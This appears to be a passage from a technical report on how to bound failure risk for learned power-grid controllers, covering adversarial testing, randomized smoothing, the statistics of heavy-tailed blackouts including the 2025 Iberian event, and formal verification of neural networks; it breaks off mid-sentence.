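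A grid attacker would usually have fewer moves than a Go player and might not have a copy of the controller. Lacking a copy makes the attack harder. Without further training, the ring attacker won only 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But secrecy is a weak defence once people understand the method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program that someone else ran online.

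### Attacks on learned grid controllers

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) found similar weaknesses in controllers for simulated grids. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, they trained an attacker that succeeded against several winners of the grid contests, with and without access to the controllers' internals.

More recent work varies the attacker's abilities. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, test a controller by falsifying its measurements while leaving the grid unchanged. One simulated attacker introduces random errors, such as missing readings. A second calculates errors that make the controller's best action look unattractive, and a third learns when interference does the most damage. Calculated errors may change a reading by at most 10%, because earlier research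 found that a grid's usual consistency checks miss errors up to that size. The tests record how often the controller changes its decision, how much its score drops, and how long the grid survives.

The choice of attack and measure can change a test's conclusion. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) compares two standard methods of calculating false measurements, one single-step and one multi-step. Against a controller with no special training, the single-step attack reduced the average score more, but the multi-step attack caused far more violations of the voltage limits. A tester who looked only at the score would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous. The study also tested on only three load profiles, too few to support a useful bound on failures under new demand.

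*ROAM* (2026) tests learned defences that keep changing a grid's configuration to confuse intruders. One performance measure was 2.6 times worse against a fully trained attacker than in the standard evaluation on a grid with 14 substations, and 1.9 times worse on one with 57. These were the worst cases, and each figure is an average over 50 runs. The gap is much smaller than in Go, but a defence that looks adequate in the standard test could miss its target by a factor of two.

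### A bound for a named attack

Testers can still make a statistical claim about a particular attacker if they fix the attack program and its limits, draw starting conditions at random, and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the number of failures. For example, KataGo played 50 games against the old ring attacker without a loss, which gives a 95% upper limit of 5.8% on its loss rate against that attacker. The limit may well be correct, but further training produced an attacker that won 47% of games, even though KataGo examined far more positions per move.

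A broader claim would cover the procedure that produces attackers. To show at 95% confidence that a fresh training run yields a successful attacker at most 5% of the time, testers need 59 independent runs, none of which produces a successful attacker. The ring attacker took about 2,200 days of computing on one graphics processor, so 59 such runs would take about 360 processor-years. Attackers on a small grid would take much less computing to train. Even then, the claim would not cover anyone with a better training method, more computing or an idea from a human expert.

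### A bound for every small perturbation

Randomized smoothing gives a bound that covers every attacker whose interference stays below a given size. In one version, the controller adds noise drawn from a bell curve to each action it proposes. An attacker who shifts the proposal by much less than the typical noise has little effect, because the shifted bell curve overlaps almost completely with the original, so most of the resulting actions could just as easily have occurred without the attack.

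Let p be the probability that the noisy controller fails when nobody attacks it. If the controller draws one noisy proposal per step, no attacker within the budget can raise the failure probability above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. B is the attacker's budget, the upper limit on the square root of the sum of the squared shifts over a whole run. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) proves a version of this bound for attackers who choose each shift in response to everything that has happened so far, provided they choose it before the controller draws the noise for that step. Testers estimate p from runs without an attack and then apply the formula, so they don't have to find the worst attack.

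The number of test runs needed rises quickly with the budget B. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, testers need 299 runs without a failure if B is zero, about 6,800 if B equals σ, and nearly 400,000 if B is twice σ. Testers can reduce B/σ by adding more noise, but a noisier controller generally does its ordinary job less well.

Khilji and colleagues tested three neural networks that steer a simulated robot towards a goal past hazards. A run succeeded if the robot incurred no safety cost before it reached the goal or 500 steps passed. For each network and each of two ways of generating the noisy proposals, they did one run from each of 256 fixed starting conditions. Between 187 and 211 runs succeeded in each of these six sets. The lower bound on the success probability ranged from 60.0% to 69.4% without an attacker, and from 56.0% to 65.7% against any attacker with a total budget of 0.02. These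 bounds hold for all six sets together with 99.9% confidence.

These figures are low for a safety claim, since they allow failure in up to 44% of runs. With so few runs and such high confidence, the researchers had to subtract 13 percentage points from the observed success rate to account for sampling error, and only about 4 more to account for the attacker. But the attacker's total budget for a run was just a tenth or so of the standard deviation of the noise in a single step.

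The result also applies only to the average over those 256 starting conditions. In 714 of the 1,209 successful runs, the robot stayed safe but did not reach the goal in time. The bound covers only shifts to the proposed actions, not the false measurements that Tjhay and colleagues study. A small measurement error could greatly change the action a network proposes, and extending the bound to measurements requires a proven limit on that change. On a grid, noise of this kind suits redispatch, where an action is an amount of power, but not switching, because a line is either open or closed and cutting one is not a small perturbation.

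A mistake in the calculation can also make the certificate false. Some systems discard part of the noisy proposals, for example when a filter rejects them. If nine out of ten are discarded and 90% of the rest agree, the agreeing proposals are only 9% of the total. Khilji and colleagues examined released image-recognition software that used the share of the remaining proposals (90% in this example) where the standard formula needs the share of all proposals (9%). They searched for counterexamples among 128 images and confirmed 12 in which the answer changed within the distance that the software's formula treated as safe. A grid controller with a runtime safety filter could have the same problem if its testers counted only the accepted actions.

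### Checking every option the attacker has

The third possibility is to show that the controller survives everything the attacker can do, so that the attacker's preferences do not matter. If the attacker cuts two lines simultaneously at a fixed moment, this takes 17,205 simulations. If the attacker can choose any of the 8,064 five-minute steps in a four-week run for that cut, it takes about 139 million simulations for each pattern of demand and weather. Allowing two cuts at different times would multiply the number again.

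*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) rules out simulating every single-line loss over a long period while the grid is running, because it would take too much computing. It instead trains the controller beforehand against an opponent that cuts lines at awkward moments. This may well produce a better controller, but it loses the guarantee that came from checking every case. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, far too many to check exhaustively. Proof methods can sometimes cover an infinite set of conditions without trying each one, but they require a mathematical model of the system.

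A complete check covers only the attacks it includes. The rule against early passing made it impossible for KataGo to lose through a premature pass, but the next attacker won by capturing stones. Similarly, a proof that covers every pair of line cuts in a power grid does not apply to an attacker who cuts three lines, or who cuts two and falsifies the measurements from a third.

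## Cascading failures in blackout records and models

Exhaustive checks and proofs cover a stated list of starting events, such as every pair of line cuts. But earlier outages cause most of the outages in a large blackout, and the number of possible sequences of outages is enormous. A few very large blackouts account for much of the total damage.

### How a cascade runs

Lines, transformers and generators have protection, which is automatic equipment that disconnects them when current or voltage leaves a set range. Protection prevents damage, but it also removes equipment from a grid that may be short of it. Dobson, Carreras and Newman describe how this produces a blackout in *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* (2004). In outline:

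1. A tree, a storm or a faulty protection device puts a line out of service.
2. The line's power moves to other lines at once, according to the laws of circuits. Some of those lines may be far away.
3. A line now carries more than its limit, or the voltage at a substation leaves its permitted range.
4. Protection disconnects the affected line or generator.
5. Power shifts again, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until everything still in service is within its limits.

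Suppose four identical lines, each with a capacity of 100 megawatts, supply a region. If the region draws 280 megawatts, each line carries 70. When one trips, the other three carry 93 each and no others trip. If the region draws 320 megawatts, 14% more, each line still carries only 80. But when one trips, the other three would have to carry 107 each, so they trip too and the region loses all 320 megawatts.

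Real networks are less uniform, but Dobson and colleagues point out that heavy loading strengthens nearly all the interactions between failures. When a line fails in a heavily loaded network, there is more power to redistribute, the other lines have less room for it, and operators have fewer options. The researchers also explain that the events in large blackouts are so often unusual because engineers design and run the grid to withstand the likely failures. The failures that still cause blackouts therefore tend to be ones that nobody anticipated, and a test made up of likely failures may contain few of the dangerous ones.

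### The number of combinations

The table gives the number of ways a grid with 3,000 branches (lines and transformers) can lose several of them at once. It also gives the time needed to simulate every case at a billion simulations a day, the rate the Brookhaven project aims for.

| Branches lost | Combinations | Time at a billion simulations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | Under a second |
| 2 | 4,498,500 | About 6 minutes |
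| 3 | About 4.5 billion | 4.5 days |
| 4 | About 3.4 trillion | 9 years |
| 5 | About 2,000 trillion | 5,500 years |

These figures are for a single pattern of demand and generation. Checking all the triples for every hour of one year would take 108 years. If the three outages happen one after another, each triple also has six possible orders, and the result can depend on what the controller does between outages. Uncertain protection settings multiply the number of cases again. If each of ten devices could have either of two settings, there are 1,024 versions of the grid to check.

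Random sampling does not rely on the list, and splitting and Random Chemistry can find dangerous combinations much faster than plain sampling. But none of these methods can find a cascade that the simulator cannot represent.

### Twenty-two years of North American blackouts

Blackout records include failures that nobody thought to simulate. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analyses reports of blackouts on the North American transmission grid from 1984 to 2006. Utilities had to report events such as an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts for more than 15 minutes, or a loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour. The records leave out the smaller and more common failures of local distribution networks.

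Large blackouts in the western North American grid follow a power law: the probability that a blackout exceeds size x is roughly proportional to x^(−α). Carreras and colleagues estimate α at 0.98 ± 0.10 when size is measured by load shed, the amount of demand that loses supply. With α equal to 1, doubling x only halves the probability.

Such a tail makes very large blackouts far more likely than an exponential tail would. The western grid lost 30,390 megawatts in August 1996. If blackouts above 100 megawatts had the same average size but followed an exponential distribution, the grid would lose at least 30,000 megawatts less than once in 100 million years.

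An exponent near 1 also makes the mean hard to determine. Blackouts between 10,000 and 100,000 megawatts are a tenth as frequent as those between 1,000 and 10,000, but they are ten times as large, so the two groups add equally to the total loss. The mean would be infinite if the power law continued forever with an exponent of 1 or less, but no blackout can exceed the whole grid's load, about 150,000 megawatts in the West, so the mean is finite. Still, extending an exponent-1 curve from the largest recorded blackout to a blackout of the whole grid adds about 400 megawatts to the mean, and the western records contain no blackout in that range.

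To measure how unstable the mean is, Carreras and colleagues took the 111 western blackouts of at least 100 megawatts, about five a year, and fitted a curve to their sizes. They drew 200,000 artificial blackouts from the curve, which had a mean of about 1,500 megawatts and a standard deviation of about 4,500. After y years of records, the standard error of the average size is therefore

4,500 / √(5y) megawatts.

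The standard error is about 2,000 megawatts after one year, which is more than the mean itself, and it takes 50 years to fall to 280 megawatts. By the same formula, reducing it to 10% of the mean takes 900 blackouts, or 180 years. In the artificial data, a single year's average was within 500 megawatts of the true mean only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average only slightly more than half the time. These figures may be optimistic, because the fitted curve gives almost no probability to blackouts larger than the largest on record.

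Carreras and colleagues therefore advise against summarising blackouts by their mean size or by conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst cases. They prefer to show the whole distribution or say how many blackouts of each size to expect. For the West, they expect a blackout above 10,000 megawatts about every 11 years.

They also estimated how much of the total risk comes from large blackouts, defining risk as probability times cost. Cost depends on duration as well as size. In the North American data, the duration of large blackouts grows roughly with the square root of the load shed, so their preferred estimate makes cost proportional to size to the power of 1.5. They then added one imaginary blackout of the entire western grid to the data to see how much the estimate changed.

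| Cost grows in proportion to | Largest blackout in the data | Risk from 100 to 1,000 MW | Risk above 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 30,390 MW | 3 | 8 |
| Size | 150,000 MW (imaginary) | 3 | 16 |
| Size to the power of 1.5 | 30,390 MW | 60 | 700 |
| Size to the power of 1.5 | 150,000 MW (imaginary) | 60 | 3,300 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios matter. Large blackouts carry more risk than medium ones in every row, so that conclusion is fairly secure. How much more is much less certain, since one additional event raises the estimate from 700 to 3,300. A risk estimate from 22 years of data depends heavily on whether the worst possible event occurred in those years.

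### What 10,000 clean scenarios leave open

Suppose a learned controller runs the western grid in 10,000 random scenarios, and no customer loses power in any of them. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A failure could black out the entire grid, so the test leaves open an average loss of up to

3/10,000 × 150,000 megawatts = 45 megawatts per scenario.

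Historically, five blackouts a year with a mean size of 1,500 megawatts come to 7,500 megawatts a year, or about 21 megawatts a day. If each scenario lasts a day, 10,000 scenarios without a blackout represent 27 years, during which the historical grid would have had about 137 blackouts. Yet this result doesn't rule out a controller whose average loss is twice the historical one. To bring the upper limit on average loss down to a tenth of the historical average, testers would need about 220,000 simulated days without a blackout, or 600 years.

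A controller with no small blackouts and an occasional total one is an extreme case, but milder versions are a concern. According to Carreras and colleagues, some measures that prevent small blackouts can make large ones more likely, sometimes after a delay.

Suppose operators cut off 100 megawatts of demand ten times a year to relieve strained lines, and the grid also has a 30,000-megawatt blackout every 25 years. A controller learns to avoid all ten cuts by moving power onto lines that still have room, which prevents 1,000 megawatts of cuts a year. But the grid now runs with less spare capacity, and if this doubles the frequency of the large blackout, the extra loss averages 1,200 megawatts a year. In a test of 299 random weeks, the controller would avoid about 57 small cuts, and even at the doubled rate, the test would have a 63% chance of containing no large blackout.

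Training can push a controller in this direction because it adjusts the controller according to the events in the training scenarios. Many of those scenarios include small overloads, but very few, if any, include the largest blackouts. Testers can check for the problem by recording how much spare capacity the controller leaves, even in scenarios where nothing fails.

### Why the tail is heavy

How far testers can extrapolate from moderate blackouts to very large ones depends on what causes the power law. Researchers have proposed two main explanations, which have different implications for a new controller.

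One is that grids operate near a critical load. Dobson and colleagues represent a cascade as a branching process, a model that biologists also use for family trees and epidemics. Each outage causes a random number of further outages, with an average of λ. If λ is below 1, cascades die out. If it is above 1, some of them grow until most of the grid has failed. For a cascade that starts with one outage, the probability of r outages in total is, for large r, roughly proportional to

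r^(−1.5) × e^(−r/r₀), where r₀ = 1/(λ − 1 − ln λ).

The power law holds up to about r₀ outages, after which the probability falls exponentially. The cutoff r₀ is 9 if λ is 0.6, about 190 if λ is 0.9, and about 20,000 if λ is 0.99. The last value is far larger than the total number of branches in a grid of 3,000.

Economic pressure could keep a grid close to this point. Spare capacity costs money, so demand tends to use it up until blackouts lead to upgrades. If so, the effects of past blackouts should persist for years. Carreras and colleagues tested for this with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a series without memory and higher if periods of large losses tend to follow one another. They found 0.60 for load shed in the eastern grid and 0.46 in the western one. These results mildly support the explanation in the East but don't support it in the West, where the power law fits the load-shed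 data better.

If grids do operate near a critical load, extrapolating from past blackouts is unsafe after the controller changes. A controller that moves λ from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the power law to blackouts of the whole grid, and tests at the old loading would not reveal this. The power law may also stop early. In *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models*, Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart (2018) studied a simplified network of N lines with random spare capacity, where the surviving lines share the load of the failed ones equally. Even at the critical load, their general result covers only numbers of failures that grow more slowly than √N. For 3,000 lines, √N is about 55, so the theory gives little support for extending the power law to the loss of 1,000 lines, a third of the grid.

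The other explanation starts from the sizes of cities, which also follow a power law. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, argue that a blackout becomes very large when line failures cut a large city off from distant generators. The shortage is then proportional to the city's demand, and the rest of the cascade matters little. In their model,

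P(blackout exceeds x) ≈ C x^(−α),

where α is the exponent for city sizes. Line capacities, loading and operating rules affect only the factor C.

This would make extrapolation much easier. Testers could take α from census data and estimate C from moderately large blackouts. A controller that halved the frequency of blackouts at the lower end of the power law would halve it at the upper end too. However, Nesti and colleagues found that C jumps at certain levels of loading, so testers would have to estimate C again if the controller loaded the lines differently.

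In simulations with artificial networks, the distribution of blackout sizes had a heavy tail when city sizes followed a power law and a light tail when they were more even. Nesti and colleagues also simulated the German grid, starting each cascade with the loss of one line. In 90% to 98% of the resulting blackouts, depending on the loading, the network split only once. That fits their account better than a branching process with many small steps. But the German model didn't reproduce the power law, because it has fewer than 600 nodes and its cities have fixed sizes. A real grid also has a fixed set of cities, so the power law can't extend to arbitrarily large blackouts there either.

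The blackout records do not settle whether the mean blackout size is finite, which requires an exponent above 1. Nesti and colleagues hold that it clearly is, and use an exponent of 1.37 for city sizes in their simulations. They cite the analysis by Carreras and colleagues in support, but its estimate for the number of customers affected in North America is 0.82 ± 0.05. Other researchers who fitted only larger blackouts got 1.14 and 1.3. A blackout affecting more than 10 million customers is about 7 times rarer than one affecting more than a million if the exponent is 0.82, and 20 times rarer if it is 1.3. Testers who extrapolate should therefore report results for a range of exponents, even if they are confident of one explanation.

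### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal lost 5,900. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes a cascade driven by high voltage rather than overloaded lines.

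Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without delivering net energy. A surplus raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers it. Lightly loaded lines produce a surplus. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, explains that lines are normally lightly loaded on sunny days, when local solar power meets much of the demand.

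Spain had few fast ways to absorb the surplus reactive power. Its renewable generators absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less when they produced less. Some conventional generators did not provide the voltage support expected of them. Operators had to manually connect shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use.

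At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada province. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across five provinces one second after that. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protection disconnected more generators. Within 24 seconds of the first loss, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

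Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when generation runs short, started in both countries but could not stop the collapse. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that such schemes sometimes make high voltage worse. The Electric Power Research Institute wrote this review for Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish utilities with an interest in who is blamed, and based it on the panel's earlier factual report and on data from the utilities.

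ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first blackout in continental Europe's interconnected grid in which generators disconnected one after another as voltage rose. A scenario library built from past European blackouts would therefore not have contained this sequence. The lack of earlier cases was weak evidence that it couldn't happen. If each year is treated as an independent trial, 20 years without such a blackout give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 14% on its annual probability.

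A scenario library built from known weaknesses could have included the conditions that led to the blackout of 28 April 2025. According to EPRI, high voltage had often disconnected Spanish generators and customers in earlier years. On 22 April, voltage at some points in the south-west rose by about 20 kilovolts in under two minutes and exceeded the 435-kilovolt limit. UKERC concludes that the conditions on 28 April "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable".

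Even with those conditions included, the simulator might not have produced a blackout. ENTSO-E's panel found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. A simulator that assumed the required settings could have kept generators connected that actually tripped. EPRI also thinks the first units probably tripped while the 400-kilovolt grid was still within its limits, because a rapid voltage rise on that grid had pushed up the voltage on the 220-kilovolt side of their transformers. A simulator would need to model those transformers, and how slowly they adjust, to reproduce the first trips.

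The Iberian sequence fits within one of RL2Grid's five-minute steps. A controller that acts once per step could not have responded during the cascade, but its earlier decisions could have made a cascade more or less likely. EPRI counted over a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Some put lines back into service to damp oscillations, which are repeated swings of power and voltage across the network. ENTSO-E's panel found that the measures against the oscillations worked but also raised the voltage. A learned controller that switches lines could also raise the voltage, and if its score counted only overloads, the lightly loaded grid would have looked safe.

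Maturana and Blackburn (2026), reporting for Euronews, quoted a description of the blackout as a "perfect storm of multiple factors". Carreras and colleagues had objected to this phrase in 2016 because it presents large blackouts as freak events, when a heavy tail means that some will occur. The phrase can also suggest that the factors coincided by chance. Suppose five conditions each occur on one day in ten. If they are independent, all five occur together about once in 270 years. But if one of them, such as a sunny day with low demand, makes each of the other four 50% likely, all five occur together about once in 160 days. Testers who draw each condition independently would almost never generate a day with all five.

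Overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia in May 2025, within weeks of the Iberian blackout. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that a separate expert panel had confirmed the cause. A scenario library updated after the Iberian blackout could have included a similar case, but the next large blackout may involve a mechanism that the library still lacks.

### Estimating how outages spread

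Waiting for large blackouts is a slow way to measure their probability. Estimating it within a factor of 2 takes about 11 occurrences. Western blackouts above 10,000 megawatts happen once every 11 years, so that estimate would take about 120 years. Carreras and colleagues suggest instead measuring how outages start and spread. The average spread, λ in the branching process, has no heavy tail, and a large utility can estimate it from about one year of its own outage records.

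To estimate λ, analysts group outages that occur close together into cascades and split each cascade into stages. They then divide the number of outages that followed an earlier one by the total number of outages, since any outage could have caused more. Suppose a utility records 1,000 initial outages in a year and 250 that followed from them. The estimate of λ is 250/1,250, or 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.013. The branching process then gives a probability of about 3.5 × 10^-9 that a cascade starting with one outage reaches 20 or more.

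The estimate of λ is fairly precise, but the prediction is very sensitive to it. A λ of 0.225, about two standard errors higher, makes such a cascade six times as likely, and a λ of 0.30 makes it 400 times as likely.

A bigger problem is that λ changes with the state of the grid, and a yearly average does not show rare periods of stress. Suppose one initial outage in 10,000 happens when the grid is so stressed that λ is 1.2. The yearly average would still be 0.20, but about 31% of the initial outages in those periods would spread to most of the grid, causing one such blackout about every 32 years. A constant λ of 0.20 gives one cascade of 20 or more outages every 280,000 years. The utility would have to estimate λ separately for stressed conditions, and a single year of records may contain no outages from the most stressed periods.

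The method is more useful for comparing controllers. Testers can run a learned controller and the current operating rules through the same simulated outages and see which has the higher λ. Even ordinary outages help estimate λ, so testers could notice that a learned controller lets failures spread further long before it causes a large blackout. If λ rises with loading under the learned controller but not under the current rules, that is a warning even if neither has caused any loss of load.

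Turning λ into a limit on lost load requires further assumptions. The model counts outages, and Carreras and colleagues describe its extension to megawatts as work in progress. If Nesti and colleagues are right about large blackouts, the number of outages matters less than whether one of them separates a large city from its supply. Line records from before April 2025 would also have shown how line outages spread, whereas the Iberian cascade spread as high voltage caused generators to disconnect.

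When records and simulations are both inadequate, analysts can use structured expert judgement. They ask several specialists separately for a range that probably contains an unknown quantity, such as the yearly chance of a total blackout. The analysts also ask for ranges on questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to specialists whose ranges contain the right answers about as often as expected.

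Experts can know of a mechanism before it appears in any blackout record. According to UKERC, the Spanish system operator had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable generators and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. Experts may also know which protection settings are unreliable or which conditions tend to occur together, and testers can use this knowledge when they build the scenario distribution.

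The resulting probabilities are much harder to check than the mechanisms. A specialist who judges ordinary outages well can still be wrong by a factor of 100 about the probability of an event nobody has seen. Pooled judgements can serve as the prior in a Bayesian analysis, but they do not have the confidence level that 299 random scenarios provide.

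## Proofs that cover every case in a model

If an engineer proves that a controller never fails under any condition in a stated set, the heavy tail of blackout sizes doesn't matter within that set, because no blackouts occur there. The proof also holds against an adaptive attacker who stays within the set. But it has to cover infinitely many combinations of demand, wind and equipment states, which is hard to do for even a single decision by a neural network.

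### Bounding what a network can output

Many neural networks consist of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it isn't. Take a tiny network with one input x, the gap between actual and forecast demand, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The network has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and its output y is the predicted spare capacity of a line:

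- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, −x)
- y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

An engineer who wants to prove that y is always positive can try interval propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

1. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1.
2. Since −x has the same range, h₂ also lies between 0 and 1.
3. Therefore y lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5.

This proof attempt fails because interval propagation gives a range for y that includes negative values, although y never falls below 0.5. The method treats the two neurons as independent, but both depend on the same x, so they can't both equal 1.

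Branching on the sign of x removes the error. If x is zero or negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at least 0.5. If x is positive, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is again at least 0.5. Both cases meet the requirement, which completes the proof.

Each neuron whose input can be positive or negative may need a split like this, and each split can double the number of cases. A network with 750 such neurons has up to 2^750 cases, a number with 226 digits. According to *E-Globe* (2026), the general problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks, so every known method can take exponentially long on some networks.

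Better bounds reduce the number of splits. One method, CROWN, bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above (1 + x)/2, and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. These two upper bounds add up to 1 for every x, so y is at least 0.5. This is the exact minimum, and finding it took no splitting because the lines preserve information about how each neuron depends on x.

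In larger networks, the lines leave a gap between the computed bound and the true worst case. An extended version, αβ-CROWN, adjusts the slopes to shrink the gap. Where the gap is still too wide, it splits neurons into separate cases and drops each case once the bounds settle it. The program ends with a proof, a counterexample, or no answer if time runs out. *E-Globe* also searches for inputs with a low output. The true worst case is at least as bad as any output found this way, so it must lie between the lowest output found and the computed lower bound.

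### Worst cases in power-system tasks

Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark have applied these tools to optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings that keep voltages, lines and generators within their limits. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues trained networks to predict the solution for grids with 57 to 793 buses, the connection points at which engineers calculate voltage. Each network has three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons. The proofs cover every pattern of demand in which each load is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

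αβ-CROWN can check whether a violation ever exceeds a given size, but it can't find the largest violation directly. Giraud and colleagues therefore ran it repeatedly, lowering the size after each success and raising it after each failure, until the range was narrow enough or the time ran out. The limit was 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones. The result is a proven ceiling, meaning that no demand in the stated range leads to a larger violation.

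The table compares these ceilings with the largest violations in 5,000 random tests, for networks that predict the voltage at every bus. Voltages are fractions of the nominal voltage. One unit of generator output is usually 100 megawatts.

| Buses | Voltage violation, largest in tests | Voltage violation, proven ceiling | Generator output violation, largest in tests | Generator output violation, proven ceiling |
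|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

Giraud and colleagues describe their work as the first verification of all operational constraints for networks of this size. They proved an upper bound on how far each constraint can be violated, and most of these bounds are well above zero. The clearest success is on the 57-bus grid, where they proved that the predicted voltages never imply an overloaded line. On the 793-bus grid, the proof still allows a voltage that is outside its permitted band by 35% of the nominal value. They accept that this figure may have to come down before operators use such networks widely. They are less worried about generator output, because software can cut an excessive setting back to the limit.

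The 57-bus grid had no voltage violations in 5,000 tests, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.06% on how often one occurs, provided demand follows the test distribution. The proof limits how large a violation can be for any demand in the range, but neither result shows that violations never happen.

The training method had a large effect on the ceilings. The networks in the table were trained with a penalty on a rough version of the ceiling. Without the penalty, the ceiling for generator output on the 793-bus grid was 3,820 units, or about 382,000 megawatts, which is too loose to be useful on a grid with a nominal load of 13,218 megawatts. The penalty reduced the ceiling to 4.66 units, but the largest violation in the tests hardly changed (0.75 without the penalty and 0.76 with it), and it rose on the two smallest grids. For generator output, the penalty seems to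 have made tight bounds much easier to prove without improving the networks' behavior in tests.

On the 118-bus grid, over 70% of the generator constraints had a ceiling below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator had a ceiling of 10.83%. The penalty reduces the average ceiling, so it can leave a few large ones.

In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) study a task closer to the running example. Their networks choose which lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk while still serving demand, a calculation that takes conventional software more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid. The researchers search for the inputs for which the network's choice leaves the most customer demand unserved, assuming that operators redispatch the generators as well as possible afterwards. Each demand can vary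 by up to 25% either way.

The search took between 1 and 31 seconds on grids with 14, 24 and 118 buses, even for networks with more than 9 million parameters. Once the network's choices became definite on-off decisions, the lost load was 1.1 to 3.6 times the largest loss in 100 random samples. This is consistent with the sampling result, which only establishes with 95% confidence that at most 3% of random inputs do worse than the worst sample. In the example that Chevalier and colleagues examine in detail, the damaging inputs combined high active power with low reactive power, which they call counterintuitive. Testers who picked scenarios by hand might therefore well have missed this combination.

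The method gives only a lower bound on the worst case, although the paper's title refers to verification. It shows that the network can cause at least a certain amount of lost load, so it is a form of falsification. A guarantee would need an upper bound, which Chevalier and colleagues leave to future work.

Neither study is close to proving anything about a whole grid with cascades. The Danish proofs vary only the demand, on a grid with a fixed layout at a single moment. They do not include line outages, protection equipment or sequences of decisions, and they do not yet include limits on how fast generators can change their output. The line-switching study covers one decision followed by an ideal response. A proof about cascades would have to cover the layouts that outages can produce. A grid with 186 lines has 2^186, or about 10^56, combinations of lines in and out of service. A cascade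 can reach only some of them, but the proof would have to establish which ones and account for the order and timing of the trips.

### From one decision to a whole run

A controller's action changes the conditions for its next action, so bounding one output isn't enough to prove that the system avoids failure. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the controlled system can enter. The engineer starts with a set of initial states, bounds the controller's actions over that set, applies the system's equations to get the next set, and repeats. If none of the sets contains a failure state, no run from the initial set fails during the period covered.

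Loose bounds can build up quickly from step to step. Let x be the deviation of a line's power flow from its target, and suppose that the controller removes half of it at every step:

next x = x + u, with u = −0.5x.

The deviation is below 0.001 after ten steps from any start between −1 and 1. Interval propagation again treats x and u as independent, so it puts the next x between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range is about −58 to 58. Better methods keep track of how the action depends on the state, or split the initial set into small pieces and analyse each piece separately, which takes more work.

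Hamilton–Jacobi reachability determines whether any control could keep the system safe. For each state, it calculates how close the system must come to failure even under the best possible control. The states from which the system can avoid failure form the largest possible safe set. Wang and colleagues apply this to their model car, whose five state variables are its two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate.

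The standard method solves the problem on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, the grid has 10 billion points for five variables and 10^18 for nine. Lin and Bansal consider the method impractical beyond about five variables, so they trained a neural network for their three cars and checked it by sampling. Even a simple model of a generator's motion uses two variables, the angle and speed of its rotor, so a model of a power network with 62 generators would have at least 124 variables.

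Certificates avoid the need to follow runs at all. The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function, V, which plays the role of stored energy. If f(x) is the next state under the controller and 0 is the target state, the conditions are:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region
- V(f(x)) < V(x) for every other x in the region

Because every step lowers V, a run that starts with V at or below some level c stays at or below c. If all states with V at or below c lie within the permitted region, the run stays safe indefinitely. In the line-flow example, V = x² works because each step divides it by four. This one line of algebra covers all future steps, whereas the bounds from interval propagation were too wide to be useful after ten.

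A barrier function, h, establishes safety without requiring the system to settle at a target. It is zero or positive on a safe set that contains only permitted states, and negative outside. If the state moves at the rate f(x) under the controller, the condition is

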